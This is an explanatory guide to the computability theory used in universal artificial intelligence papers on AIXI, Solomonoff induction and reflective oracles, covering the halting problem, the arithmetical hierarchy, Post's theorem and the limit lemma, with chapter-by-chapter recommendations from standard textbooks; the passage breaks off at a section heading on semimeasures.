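# Learning computability theory for universal artificial intelligence: which books and which chapters

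## The papers to be read and the books that prepare for them

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems a mechanical procedure can solve and sorts the unsolvable ones by difficulty. It goes back to 1936, when Alan Turing published a formal definition of a computing machine. Older books call the subject recursion theory and use "recursive" to mean "computable".

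Universal artificial intelligence is a younger and much smaller field than computability theory. Its researchers ask how an agent would predict and act if it had unlimited computing power, and they prove theorems about the answer. No program can compute what the best-known of these ideal agents do, so the researchers use logicians' terms for how far something is from being computable. Most machine-learning researchers never took a course that teaches these terms, and the standard textbooks cover far more of them than the papers use.

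### Programs, lists and the halting problem

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an unlimited tape of cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the rule for the current state and the symbol under the head determines what the head writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. If the machine reaches a halting state, it stops, and the contents of the tape are its output. Any ordinary programming language with unlimited memory computes exactly the same functions, so readers can take "Turing machine" in a paper to mean "program".

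A program that takes and returns whole numbers may run forever on some inputs, so it computes a partial function, which has a value only at the inputs on which the program halts. Logicians call such functions partial computable. If the program halts on every input, the function is total, and "computable function" alone usually means a total one. A set of numbers is computable, or decidable, if some program halts on every n and outputs yes if n is in the set and no if it isn't.

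The theory needs partial functions. Every program is a finite text, so we can number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write φ(e, n) for the result, if there is one, of running program e on input n. A single program, called a universal machine, can compute φ(e, n) from e and n by decoding e into the program it numbers and carrying out that program's instructions one at a time, as an interpreter does.

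No such list exists for the total functions alone. If a program could list programs for exactly the total computable functions f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, then the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would be total and computable, so it would have to be on the list. But g differs from each fₙ at input n, so it can't be. For partial functions, the same construction causes no contradiction. If program d computes φ(n, n) + 1, then φ(d, d) = φ(d, d) + 1, so φ(d, d) has no value.

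A set is computably enumerable (c.e.) when some program can list its members, in any order and perhaps forever. Older books and several of the AI papers write "recursively enumerable" (r.e.). One example in Soare's *Turing Computability* (2016) is the set of theorems of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A program can list every proof, but no program can decide for an arbitrary sentence whether a proof exists.

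The c.e. sets are also exactly the sets of inputs on which some program halts. Given a program that lists a set, we can build a second one that, on input n, runs the listing and halts when n appears. Conversely, given a program p, we can list the inputs on which it halts by running it for one step on input 0, then for two steps on inputs 0 and 1, then for three steps on inputs 0, 1 and 2, and so on, printing each input on which p has halted so far. We interleave the runs because p may never halt on input 0, and if we waited for it to finish, we would never reach input 1. This method is called dovetailing, and the papers on universal agents use it often.

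If n is in a c.e. set, listing the set's elements will eventually confirm it, but if n is not in the set, the listing may run forever without giving an answer. When the complement is also c.e., one can run both listings in parallel until n appears in one of them, so the set is computable.

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program halts. Let K be the set of all e for which φ(e, e) has a value, which are the programs that halt when given their own number as input. K is c.e. because "run e on e" is itself a program and halts on exactly these inputs. But K is not computable. Suppose a program h always halted and correctly output whether e halts on e. Then we could write a program d that runs h on its input e, loops forever if h outputs "halts", and stops if h outputs "does not halt". When d is run on its own number, it loops if h outputs that it halts, and stops if h outputs that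 it doesn't. Since h is wrong in both cases, no such h exists.

So the complement of this set is not c.e., since otherwise we could compute the set by listing it and its complement side by side. It also follows that no program can decide for arbitrary e and n whether e halts on n, because the case n = e is already undecidable.

### The ideal objects and the eight papers

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, predicts the next symbol of a sequence by averaging over all programs that could have produced the symbols so far. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight in the average. If the data come from any computable probability distribution, the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

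Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends this idea from prediction to action. It weights possible environments by their simplicity, updates the weights based on what it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

An oracle is an outside source of answers that a program can query. A reflective oracle answers whether a given randomised program outputs 1 with probability above a given number, even when that program queries the same oracle. It avoids contradiction because it may answer at random in borderline cases.

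Eight works, the target papers, set the standard for what a newcomer has to know:

- *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, by Leike and Hutter (July 2015), grades four versions of Solomonoff's prior by how far each is from computable.
- *Reflective Oracles*, by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (August 2015), introduces these oracles and derives Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, from agents that consult one.
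- *On the Computability of AIXI*, by Leike and Hutter (October 2015), contains the proof that AIXI is not limit computable (no program's successive guesses converge to its choices) and that a near-optimal version is.
- *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (September 2016), constructs a limit-computable reflective oracle and uses it to let learning agents hold workable beliefs about one another.
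- *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (November 2016), Leike's thesis, treats the complexity of AIXI and its relatives in section 6.3.
- *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, carries the date September 2024, came out in August 2025, and repairs and extends the 2016 paper.
- *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (November 2025), uses reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions along with the world.
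- *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, by Kusum (August 2026), gives a predictor that learns partial regularities which the ordinary Solomonoff predictor can miss.

The papers are best read slightly out of chronological order. The AIXI paper should come first, because Leike and Hutter refer to it as previous work in their Solomonoff paper and reuse its notation. The 2016 paper is the shorter account of the limit-computable oracle, but Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also wrote that paper, say that it did not fully correctly state or prove a solution to the original grain of truth problem. Their later version is therefore better for readers who want to check the proofs.

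A reader who has followed the halting proof already knows one of the main tools of these papers. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a machine that queries the oracle about whether the machine itself will return 1 with probability above one half, and then returns the opposite of the oracle's answer. Any oracle with a fixed answer fails on this machine, just as h failed on d. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering with a fair coin toss, so the machine returns 1 half the time.

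Leike and Hutter apply the same method to prediction to show that Solomonoff's prior M is not computable. If it were, a program could produce a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which M gives a probability of at most one half. M would then give the first t bits a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ, which approaches zero as t grows. But the sequence would be computable, and for any computable sequence, the probability M gives the first t bits stays above some fixed positive number.

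No program can enumerate the class of total computable functions, and Kusum points out that the same is true of the computable probability distributions. Solomonoff induction, which averages over distributions, therefore also admits defective ones, whose probabilities may add up to less than one. As a result, programs can only approximate its predictor.

### Who wants this knowledge now

Meulemans and Nasser work in Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, so the readership now extends beyond logic departments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AIXI as the upper bound of a formal measure of intelligence, and says the big crux is that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

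The clearest demand comes from AIXI Labs, a new AI safety organisation that studies risks and safeguards in variants of AIXI and hopes to apply the results to agents built on language models. Two of its researchers, Cole Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar, supervised Kusum's paper, which came out of a PIBBSS research fellowship. AIXI Labs also runs its own fellowships. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists them as quarterly, with a stipend of roughly £5,000 to £10,000, and as best suited to PhD-level candidates who either have a background in algorithmic information theory or are strong in machine learning and interested in the theory. The machine-learning candidates are the most likely to need a reading list, though they may need less theory than Kusum did because AIXI Labs plans to make later rounds more empirical.

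People disagree about whether the theory describes real systems. AIXI Labs argues that agents trained over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, but concedes that the claim needs more rigour. A commenter on its announcement found it plausible that one could define a sequence of agents that converges this way, but saw little reason to expect systems trained by today's methods to do so.

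### The books

The papers' citations are a fair first guide to the books a reader will want. Leike and Hutter cite section 1.4 of Nies's *Computability and Randomness* (2009) for the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts sets by how many alternating quantifiers their definitions need. For the machine behind Solomonoff's prior, they cite section 4.5 of the 2008 edition of Li and Vitányi's *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, now in its fourth edition. They cite Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (copyright 2005, published October 2004) for the agent. Wyeth and colleagues cite its successor, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024).

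A logician would more likely recommend Rogers's *Theory of Recursive Functions and Effective Computability* (1967) or one of Soare's two books, the older of which is *Recursively Enumerable Sets and Degrees* (1987). A degree, in that title, is a level of computing power that several sets may share. Downey and Hirschfeldt's *Algorithmic Randomness and Complexity* (2010) is the largest of the eight. Kusum's bibliography lists Li and Vitányi, Hutter's first book, and one book outside the eight, Weihrauch's *Computable Analysis*, for computing with real numbers. It lists none of the four books above.

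| Book | Pages | Intended reader | Stated prerequisites | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers, 1967 | xix + 482 | None named; in a series on higher mathematics | None listed | General theory of recursive functions |
| Soare, 1987 | xviii + 437 | Logicians; theoretical computer scientists | None listed | Full account of c.e. sets and their degrees |
| Soare, 2016 | xxxvi + 263 | Advanced undergraduates, graduate students, researchers | None listed | Classical computability, from Turing and Post to current methods |
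| Li and Vitányi, 4th ed. 2019 | xxiii + 834 | Advanced undergraduates, graduate students, researchers in any science | None; described as self-contained | Kolmogorov complexity and its applications |
| Nies, 2009 | 450 | Graduates and researchers in computability, computer science, measure theory | None listed | How computability and randomness bear on each other |
| Downey and Hirschfeldt, 2010 | xxviii + 855 | Graduate students and researchers | None; a background part supplies them | Reference work on algorithmic randomness |
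| Hutter, 2005 | xx + 278 | AI researchers and theorists; taught to graduate students | None listed | AIXI, built from decision theory and algorithmic information theory |
| Hutter and colleagues, 2024 | 516 | Late undergraduates | None; a background chapter supplies them | Gentler introduction to AIXI, with twenty years of later results |

A book marked "None listed" may still have prerequisites. Publishers describe the people they hope to sell to, and readers of a book for "graduates and researchers" generally need to be able to write proofs. The 2024 textbook is the only one of the eight that includes undergraduates in its intended readership and has a chapter of mathematical background written for universal AI. Hutter and colleagues say it is both a prequel to the 2005 book, because it teaches the prerequisites more gently, and a sequel, but not a second edition. Li and Vitányi provide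 solutions to exercises, and their preface includes plans for several one-semester courses.

The books overlap a good deal, and a reader needs only one of their introductions to computability theory. Nies starts from partial computable functions and c.e. sets, Downey and Hirschfeldt have a chapter on computability theory in their background part, and the first part of Soare's 2016 book builds the subject up from the definition of a Turing machine.

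### Which chapters count as needed

The eight books total more than 4,100 pages, so each chapter is judged by how much it helps with the target papers. A chapter is needed if the reader cannot follow some definition or proof step in a target paper without it, and useful if it shortens or extends a proof in one. Any other chapter is a detour, even if its mathematics is good.

How strictly to apply this depends on the reader's goal. Some readers only want to understand the statements, such as what it means that AIXI is not limit computable, or how to read the table in which Leike and Hutter place each agent at a level of the arithmetical hierarchy. They need only the definitions, and can stop reading the paper by Meulemans and colleagues at page 82, before the appendices.

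Checking proofs requires more preparation. The proofs in that paper fill pages 100 to 166, and even a short one can depend on a fact from the textbooks. For example, to conclude that Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable, Leike and Hutter divide one function by another, both of which a program can approximate from below. The reader has to know why a program can produce guesses that converge to the quotient of two such functions.

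For a reader who hopes to prove new results, the useful chapters matter almost as much as the needed ones. Leike and colleagues find their oracle by searching a tree of finite approximations with a custom algorithm. A reader can verify that search without any general theory of infinite trees, but one who knows that theory, which the second part of Soare's 2016 book covers, may get a stronger oracle with less work. AIXI Labs lists as an open question whether any limit-computable predictor is superior to Solomonoff induction, and an answer could well use theorems that no target paper has yet cited.

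Even this reader can skip some chapters. The third part of the same book, on minimal degrees, seems unnecessary for any of the three aims. The priority arguments at the end of the first part also seem unnecessary, though the chapters just before them are among the most needed. Priority arguments are a technique for building c.e. sets that satisfy many conflicting requirements at once.

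## Self-reference, oracle machines and the arithmetical hierarchy

Leike and Hutter's AIXI paper covers most of the computability theory it uses in less than a page of preliminaries. It cites three items from chapter 1 of Nies: Definition 1.2.1, on translating one problem into another; Definition 1.4.10, on the levels of the arithmetical hierarchy; and Theorem 1.4.13, Post's theorem, which connects those levels to machines with oracles. Their Solomonoff paper cites the same three. Both papers also use the limit lemma without citing a source, and the papers on reflective oracles add Kleene's recursion theorem. To understand Post's theorem, a reader also needs to know about oracle machines and an operation called the jump. That completes the list, and most of the items on it take a page or two to learn.

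### Reducing one problem to another

A set A is many-one reducible to a set B, written A ≤m B, if there is a total computable function f such that, for every x, x is in A exactly when f(x) is in B. The function f translates each question about A into a single question about B. If a program decides B, we can decide whether x is in A by running that program on f(x). Logicians mostly use the contrapositive, which says that if A is undecidable and A ≤m B, then B is undecidable too.

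Soare's *Turing Computability* reduces the halting set K to the set of programs that halt on every input. The reduction f maps x to the number of a new program that ignores its input, runs program x on input x, and outputs 1 if that run stops. The new program halts on every input if x is in K, and on no input otherwise. Computing f(x) takes a short and predictable time because it only involves inserting x into a fixed program text. No program is run, so f can't get stuck when program x runs forever, which beginners often worry about. This step relies on the parameter theorem, also called the s-m-n theorem.

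A set is hard for a class of sets if every set in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to it. K, for example, is complete for the c.e. sets.

The target papers use reductions to prove lower bounds, which show that no better analysis could make an agent easier to compute. In one proof, Leike and Hutter take any c.e. set A and design an environment in which the agent, after a history that encodes a number n, has two actions. The first earns a reward of ½ at every later step. The second earns 1 at every later step if n is in A, but if n isn't in A, the environment ends and the agent gets nothing more. In the agent's prior, this environment has weight ½ and the ordinary universal mixture has weight ⅛, so the values of the two actions differ by at least ⅛ in either case. An agent that is always within 1/9 of the best value must therefore pick the second action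 exactly when n is in A, so computing its choices would decide A. The reduction is the function that sends n to the pair of the history encoding n and the second action. The result holds for a finite lifetime and a specially built universal machine.

### Programs that use their own code

Kleene's recursion theorem allows a program to use its own number. More precisely, for every partial computable function ψ(e, n) there is a number e such that φ(e, n) = ψ(e, n) for all n, where both sides may be undefined. The function ψ describes what a program should do given its own number e, and program e does this.

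To prove this, for any two-input program x, let s(x) be the number of the one-input program we get by fixing the first input of x to be x itself. By the parameter theorem, s is computable, so there is a two-input program, with some number p, that computes ψ(s(x), n) from x and n. Let e = s(p). Running e on n means running p on the inputs p and n, which gives ψ(s(p), n) = ψ(e, n).

Many books instead state the theorem as a fixed-point theorem, which says that for every total computable f, there is an e such that programs e and f(e) compute the same function. This follows from the first form if we take ψ(e, n) to be φ(f(e), n). The two programs usually have different texts, since only their behaviour has to agree.

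Fallenstein and colleagues need the theorem for their machine that queries a reflective oracle about its own output and then returns the opposite. To make that query, the machine must be able to write down its own description. The version of the theorem for ordinary programs isn't quite enough, because this machine also consults an oracle. Simpson's graduate lecture notes, *Degrees of Unsolvability* (2009), state the version for programs that call an oracle g, in which a single e works for every g. So the text of a self-referring machine can be fixed before anyone has built the oracle it will consult. Simpson leaves the proof to the reader, but it is the one above with "oracle program" in place of "program".

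Leike and Hutter's two papers don't depend on the theorem. To show that AIXI isn't computable, Leike and Hutter suppose that a program computes AIXI's choices and then build an environment that simulates that program. The environment gives a reward of 0 while the agent acts as the simulation predicts, and 1 at every step from the first deviation on. The environment contains the agent's program, and no program has to contain itself.

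### Oracle machines and the jump

Alan Turing introduced oracles in his doctoral dissertation, published in 1939. The idea took up only half a page, according to *Turing Reducibility*, the third chapter of Soare's *Turing Computability* (2016). An oracle machine is an ordinary Turing machine that can also check, at any step, whether a number is in a fixed set A and get the correct answer at once. Its program is still a finite text, but A may be a set whose membership no ordinary program can decide. Simpson adds this ability as a single instruction that replaces the number n in a memory register with g(n), where g is the oracle. This is perhaps the easiest version for a programmer to picture.

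In 1944, Emil Post used oracle machines to compare problems. A set B is Turing reducible to A, written B ≤T A, if some oracle machine decides B when its oracle is A. This is looser than many-one reducibility. A many-one reduction makes one query and must return the answer unchanged, while a Turing reduction can make any finite number of queries, base each one on earlier answers, and use the answers in any computable way. For example, the complement of K is Turing reducible to K, because an oracle machine can decide it by querying K once and reversing the answer. But it isn't many-one reducible to K, because any set that is many-one reducible to a c.e. set is c.e., and the complement of K isn't.

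A computation that halts takes finitely many steps, so it makes only finitely many oracle queries. Changing the oracle only at numbers the computation never queried leaves the result the same. Simpson calls this the finite use principle. It lets us build an oracle from finite pieces, as Leike and colleagues do when they search through finite approximations to a reflective oracle. Once a piece answers every query in a halting computation, later additions can't change that computation.

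The halting problem has a version for every oracle. The jump of A, written A′, is the set of all e such that program e, with oracle A, halts on input e. The argument that K isn't computable carries over word for word if every machine in it may consult A, so A′ is never computable from A. Logicians call this relativising the proof to A. The empty set is no help as an oracle, so its jump ∅′ is just K. The next jump, ∅′′, is the halting problem for machines that can consult K, and is strictly harder than K. We write ∅⁽ⁿ⁾ for the result of n jumps. Leike and Hutter refer to this sequence of jumps when they describe each level of the hierarchy as what a Turing machine can compute with a halting oracle for the level below.

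### Counting quantifiers

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts sets by the logical form of their definitions, and at first sight it has nothing to do with oracles. A set B is Σn if there is a computable relation R such that x is in B exactly when

∃y₁ ∀y₂ ∃y₃ … R(x, y₁, …, yₙ),

where "there exists" (∃) and "for all" (∀) alternate, n quantifiers in all, beginning with ∃. B is Πn if it has a definition of the same kind that begins with ∀, which is the same as saying that its complement is Σn. B is Δn if it is both Σn and Πn. Many papers write Σ⁰₂ for Σ2. The superscript 0 says that the quantifiers range over numbers, and within the target papers a reader can ignore it.

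| Level | Form of the definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | ∃a R | Programs that halt on their own number |
| Π1 | ∀a R | Programs that don't halt on their own number |
| Σ2 | ∃a ∀b R | Programs that halt on only finitely many inputs |
| Π2 | ∀a ∃b R | Programs that halt on every input |
| Σ3 | ∃a ∀b ∃c R | Programs that halt on all but finitely many inputs |

The Σ1 sets are exactly the c.e. sets, because "there exists a y" is a search that a program can carry out. Δ1 sets are therefore c.e. and have c.e. complements, so they are computable.

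To place a set, we write down any definition of it, move the quantifiers to the front and count. Soare (2016), in *The Arithmetical Hierarchy*, chapter 4 of the same book, proves the rules for counting:

- Neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind merge into one, because a single number can encode a pair.
- Negation turns each ∃ into ∀ and each ∀ into ∃.
- A bounded quantifier, such as "for all z below y", costs nothing.

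Only the last rule needs a proof. Suppose that for each z below y there is a u with some property P(z, u). There are finitely many such z, so we can collect one u for each into a finite list. The statement is then equivalent to saying that there is a list whose entry for each z below y has the property. This moves the ∃ to the front and the bounded ∀ inside, where a program has only finitely many cases to check.

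Leike and Hutter use these rules without proof, and much of their work on upper bounds consists of counting quantifiers. To classify the statement that the best achievable value in an environment exceeds a number q, they derive a formula that begins "for all ℓ, for all m₀, there is an m ≥ m₀ and there is a k", followed by a comparison that a program can make. The two "for all" quantifiers merge, and so do the two "there is" quantifiers, so the statement is Π2. However, the formula can also hold when the value only equals q, just as the numbers 1/m are all greater than zero but their limit is zero. If we replace "exceeds q" with "is at least q", a small change to the formula makes it exact, with the same two quantifiers.

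The Δ levels are relevant to policies, which assign one action to each history. Leike and Hutter show that a policy that is Σn or Πn is also Δn. Because there are finitely many actions, "the policy chooses a" is equivalent to "the policy chooses none of the others", and the negation turns a Σn definition into a Πn one and vice versa.

### Example: the programs that halt on every input

Let Tot be the set of all e such that program e halts on every input. From the definition, e is in Tot exactly when

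∀n ∃s (program e halts on input n within s steps).

A program can check the part in brackets by running e on n for s steps and seeing whether it has stopped. The relation is therefore computable, and since the quantifiers are ∀∃, Tot is Π2. Without the step count, the bracket would be just "program e halts on input n", which isn't computable, and counting the quantifiers would put Tot one level too low.

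This only gives an upper bound, since a cleverer definition might need fewer quantifiers. To rule that out, Soare shows that every Π2 set reduces to Tot. Take any Π2 set A, so that x is in A exactly when for all y there is a z with R(x, y, z). For each x, write a program that, on input u, searches for a z that works for y = 0, then for a z that works for y = 1, and so on up to y = u, and then halts. If x is in A, every search succeeds and the program halts on every input. If x isn't in A, some y has no z, and the program runs forever on input y and on all larger inputs. So x is in A exactly when the program is in Tot, and Tot is Π2-complete. It follows that Tot isn't Σ2, because otherwise every Π2 set would be Σ2, and the levels are known to differ.

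The Solomonoff paper uses almost the same program as the example of Tot, except that "halts on every input" becomes "never stops printing". To show that a variant of Solomonoff's prior isn't limit computable, Leike and Hutter take a Π2 set A and give each n a program that first prints a string identifying n. The program then searches for a witness for k = 0, then for k = 1 and so on, and prints another 0 each time it finds one. It prints forever exactly when n is in A. The variant counts only programs whose output is infinite, so its value at the identifying string depends on whether n is in A.

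### Post's theorem

Post's theorem says that the levels of definitions and the levels of oracles are the same. For every n ≥ 0:

- B is Σn+1 exactly when a machine with oracle ∅⁽ⁿ⁾ can list B.
- B is Δn+1 exactly when a machine with oracle ∅⁽ⁿ⁾ can decide B.

It also says that ∅⁽ⁿ⁾ is itself Σn-complete for each n above zero.

The case n = 1 shows how the proof works. Suppose x is in B exactly when there is a y such that R(x, y, z) holds for all z. For fixed x and y, a program can search for a z at which R fails, and the oracle K determines whether that search ever stops. A machine with oracle K can therefore try each y in turn and list x as soon as it finds one for which the search never stops. Conversely, suppose a machine with oracle K lists B. It lists each x in B after finitely many steps and oracle questions, so x is in B exactly when there is a finite record of a run that lists x and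 in which all the oracle's answers are true. A "yes" answer means that some program halts, which is an ∃ statement, and a "no" answer means that some program never halts, which is a ∀ statement. The ∃ can be moved to the front with the one for the record, so the whole statement has the form ∃∀ and B is Σ2.

A machine with oracle K can't decide whether a program e is in Tot, because it would have to check infinitely many inputs. But it can list the programs that aren't in Tot, by using K to check one input after another until it finds one on which e doesn't halt.

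Leike and Hutter quote the theorem with an oracle for a Σn−1-complete set in the AIXI paper, but for a Σn−1-hard set in the Solomonoff paper. "Complete" is correct, because a hard set can lie far above Σn−1 in the hierarchy, and a machine with an oracle for such a set could list many sets that aren't Σn.

The theorem also explains why ties make an agent harder to compute. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that compares the values of its actions and follows a fixed order of preference when two are equal. If a program can approximate two values to any precision, it can confirm that one is greater once the approximations separate. If the values are equal, the approximations never separate, so the program can't confirm the tie. So "greater than" is a Σ1 condition and "at least" is a Π1 condition, and choosing an action requires both. A machine with oracle K can decide both, so the choice is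 Δ2, one level above the values. The same argument applies at every level. An agent that may choose any action within some fixed distance of the best avoids the extra level, because it doesn't have to distinguish a tie from a very small difference.

### Guesses that converge

A set A is limit computable if there is a computable function g(x, s), with values 0 and 1, such that for each x the sequence g(x, 0), g(x, 1), g(x, 2), ... eventually stays at 1 if x is in A and at 0 if not. *Math 29* (2022), a handout from a Dartmouth course, points out that a sequence of whole numbers has a limit only if it is constant from some point on, so for each x the value of g(x, s) changes only finitely many times as s increases.

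By the limit lemma, which Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1959, a set A is limit computable exactly when it is Δ2, and exactly when it is Turing reducible to K. Post's theorem already gives the equivalence of the last two conditions. If A is limit computable, then it is Δ2 because x is in A exactly when there is a stage after which every guess is 1, which has the form ∃∀, and also exactly when after every stage there is a later guess of 1, which has the form ∀∃. Conversely, if A is Turing reducible to K, we can compute the guesses using an oracle machine that decides A from K. At stage s, we run the machine for s steps, and when it queries whether a program is in K, we answer yes only if that program has halted within s steps. We guess the machine's output if the run has finished, and 0 otherwise. The run with the true oracle makes finitely many queries, so the guess is right once s is large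 enough for our answers to all of them to be right and for the run to finish.

K is the simplest example. At stage s, we guess that e is in K if program e has halted on its own number within s steps, and otherwise that it isn't. The table shows the guesses for four imaginary programs. A halts after 2 steps, B after 5, C after 900, and D never halts.

| Stage | Program A | Program B | Program C | Program D |
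|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | **yes** | no | no | no |
| 5 | yes | **yes** | no | no |
| 100 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 899 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 900 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| 1,000,000 | yes | yes | yes | no |

Every column is correct from some stage on. But at stage 899, someone who has only the table can't tell that the column for D has been correct since stage 1, because it is identical to the column for C, where the guess is about to change.

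No program can compute, for every e, a stage m(e) from which the guess never changes. If one could, we could decide K by computing m(e), running e on itself for that many steps and reading off the guess, but K is undecidable. Such a stage does exist for each e, and for a finite collection of programs someone could write the stages down.

For K, a "yes" is final, but for some other limit-computable sets even a "yes" can be reversed. One example is the set of pairs of programs (a, b) in which a halts on its own number and b doesn't. The natural guess starts at "no", changes to "yes" if a halts first, and changes back to "no" if b halts later.

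Leike and Hutter call a limit-computing program an anytime algorithm, since one can stop it at any time and take the current answer. They propose that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because a model above that level would be useless for guiding practical research. This requirement guarantees little, as the table shows, because an agent can be limit computable even if nobody ever knows whether its current answer is close to the final one. They acknowledge that nobody knows how long is long enough to run such an agent.

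To show that something isn't limit computable, one assumes that converging guesses exist and uses them to construct converging guesses for a set known to have none. In the proof about the variant of Solomonoff's prior, Leike and Hutter arrange for two of its values to differ by 2⁻ⁿ⁻² if n is in A and to be equal otherwise. If guesses for the two values converged, the difference between the guesses would eventually stay above 2⁻ⁿ⁻³ if n is in A and below it otherwise. That would make A limit computable, which is impossible because they chose A to be Π2 and not Δ2. The printed inequality subtracts the two values in the wrong order, but this doesn't affect the argument.

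### How the books teach it

| Source | Pace | Proofs | Exercises | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nies, 1.1 to 1.4 | Fast | Short, routine steps omitted | Yes, with solutions | Modern |
| Soare, chapters 1 to 4 | Moderate | Mostly full | Many | Modern |
| Rogers, chapters 11, 14 and 15 | Slow | Full, with much discussion | Many | Dated |
| Downey and Hirschfeldt, chapter 2 | Fast | Main theorems | None | Modern |

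A great advantage of Nies's book is that Leike and Hutter cite it. Section 1.1 covers partial computable functions and c.e. sets, section 1.2 covers many-one reductions, Turing reductions and the jump, and section 1.4 covers the limit lemma and then the hierarchy. The recursion theorem is in section 1.1, though the table of contents doesn't list it. Solutions to the exercises of every chapter are at the back, which helps readers studying alone. But chapter 1 is preparation for a book on randomness and moves quickly. It also includes material that no target paper needs, such as weak truth-table reducibility, which limits in advance how much of the oracle a machine may consult, and the n-c.e. sets, for which the guess about each element's membership may change at most n times.

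Soare covers the same ground in about a hundred pages and explains more. Part I marks important sections with one or two stars, but Soare chose them for future logicians, so they don't always match what a reader of the target papers needs. Section 2.5, on a kind of game used to construct c.e. sets, has two stars but isn't needed here. Section 4.1 has no stars, although it defines the hierarchy and gives the rules for counting quantifiers, which these papers use constantly. The needed parts, a little under fifty pages in total, are sections 1.5 and 1.6 on programs and unsolvable problems, 2.1 and 2.2 on c.e. sets and the recursion theorem, 3.2 to 3.6 on oracles, the jump and the limit lemma, and 4.1 to 4.3.1 on the hierarchy, ending with the classification of Tot. Starting at chapter 4 doesn't work well, because its proof of Post's theorem relies on results about oracles and the jump from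 chapter 3.

Rogers spreads the same material more widely. Many-one reducibility is in chapter 7, Turing reducibility in chapter 9, the recursion theorem in chapter 11, the jump in chapter 13 and the hierarchy in chapter 14. Chapter 15 extends the hierarchy from sets of numbers to sets of functions and sets of sets, which these papers don't need. Of these writers, Rogers explains most patiently what the recursion theorem means and how to use it, so chapter 11 is worth trying for a reader who finds the proof above correct but mysterious. The book is still used as a reference, and Miller's *Lecture notes in Computability Theory* puts it first in a list of general references. The main obstacle is the dated vocabulary, but Leike and Hutter use some of the same older terms, so a reader has to learn to translate them anyway.

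Downey and Hirschfeldt's second background chapter covers computability theory, and its early part has everything listed here in a sensible order. They wrote it as a review and to fix notation for the rest of the book. It has no exercises, so it's a poor place to learn a subject in which most of the skill lies in placing sets in the hierarchy and building reductions oneself. Readers who already own the book for its chapters on randomness won't need Nies as well.

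The computability part of chapter 2 in Hutter, Quarel and Catt is the closest to universal AI and the easiest to begin with. The chapter also covers probability, information theory and Kolmogorov complexity, so it can't treat any of them in depth. It is probably enough for readers who only want to understand the statement of a theorem. Those who want to check the lower bounds, which use reductions from Π2 and Σ3 sets, will need more practice than a summary can give.

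Two sets of free notes are worth having alongside the books. Terwijn's *Syllabus Computability Theory* (2004) finishes Turing reducibility, the jump and limit computable sets within 45 pages. It has exercises after each of the main chapters and requires little beyond some familiarity with first-order logic. Simpson's notes are too terse for a beginner, since many of the proofs are one line long or missing, but they state the basic theorems for oracle machines from the start, which is the form needed for the papers on reflective oracles.

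Soare's 2016 book is the best first source. Terwijn's notes are free and about as long as the selection above, but Soare's book continues, in the same notation, to the theory of infinite trees, which readers interested in reflective oracles may want next. Sections 1.1 to 1.4 of Nies are the best reference for looking things up by number while reading the papers. The best exercise to do before reading Leike and Hutter is to show, without looking at the proof, that the set of programs that halt on only finitely many inputs is Σ2-complete. The proof uses the program from the example of Tot.

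## Functions approximated from below, and semimeasures

The limit lemma is about sets, where each guess is yes or no. Solomonoff's prior assigns every string a probability, which is a real number. The digits of most real numbers never end or repeat, so a program can't output such a number and stop. It can only output fractions that get closer and closer to it. Introductory books on computability cover this only briefly, because they deal mainly with whole numbers. The target papers therefore need a second set of definitions, and they don't all use the same ones.

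### Four ways to approximate a function

Let f be a function that assigns a real number f(x) to every string x. Each of these definitions asks for a single program that works for every x:

- f is estimable if the program, given x and n, outputs a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of f(x).
- f is lower semicomputable if the program computes fractions φ(x, k) that never decrease as k grows and converge to f(x).
- f is upper semicomputable if the program computes fractions that never increase and converge to f(x).
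- f is limit computable if the program computes fractions that converge to f(x), whether they rise, fall or do both.

A function is estimable exactly when it is both lower and upper semicomputable. If we can approximate it from both sides, we can run the approximations until they differ by less than 2⁻ⁿ. Conversely, if the function is estimable, subtracting 2⁻ⁿ from the nth estimate gives a lower bound, and the largest lower bound so far never decreases. Adding 2⁻ⁿ gives upper bounds in the same way.

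If we can approximate a number from one side only, we never know how close we are to it. The standard example is a number built from the halting set K, and *Subshifts on groups and computable analysis* (2025) uses a number of this kind. Let c be the sum of 2⁻ᵉ⁻¹ over all e in K. We can approximate c from below by adding 2⁻ᵉ⁻¹ to a running total whenever a program e halts on its own number. But if we could also estimate c to any precision, we could decide K. To find out whether e is in K, we would wait until the running total was less than 2⁻ᵉ⁻¹ below c. If program e hadn't halted by then, it never would, because its contribution would push the total above c.

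Some arithmetic operations preserve lower semicomputability. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) lists sums, powers of two and rounding up to a whole number, but not division. As the approximations of a positive function f rise, those of 1/f fall, so 1/f is upper semicomputable but may not be lower semicomputable. This matters for Solomonoff induction because its predictions are quotients.

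### Probabilities that can leak away

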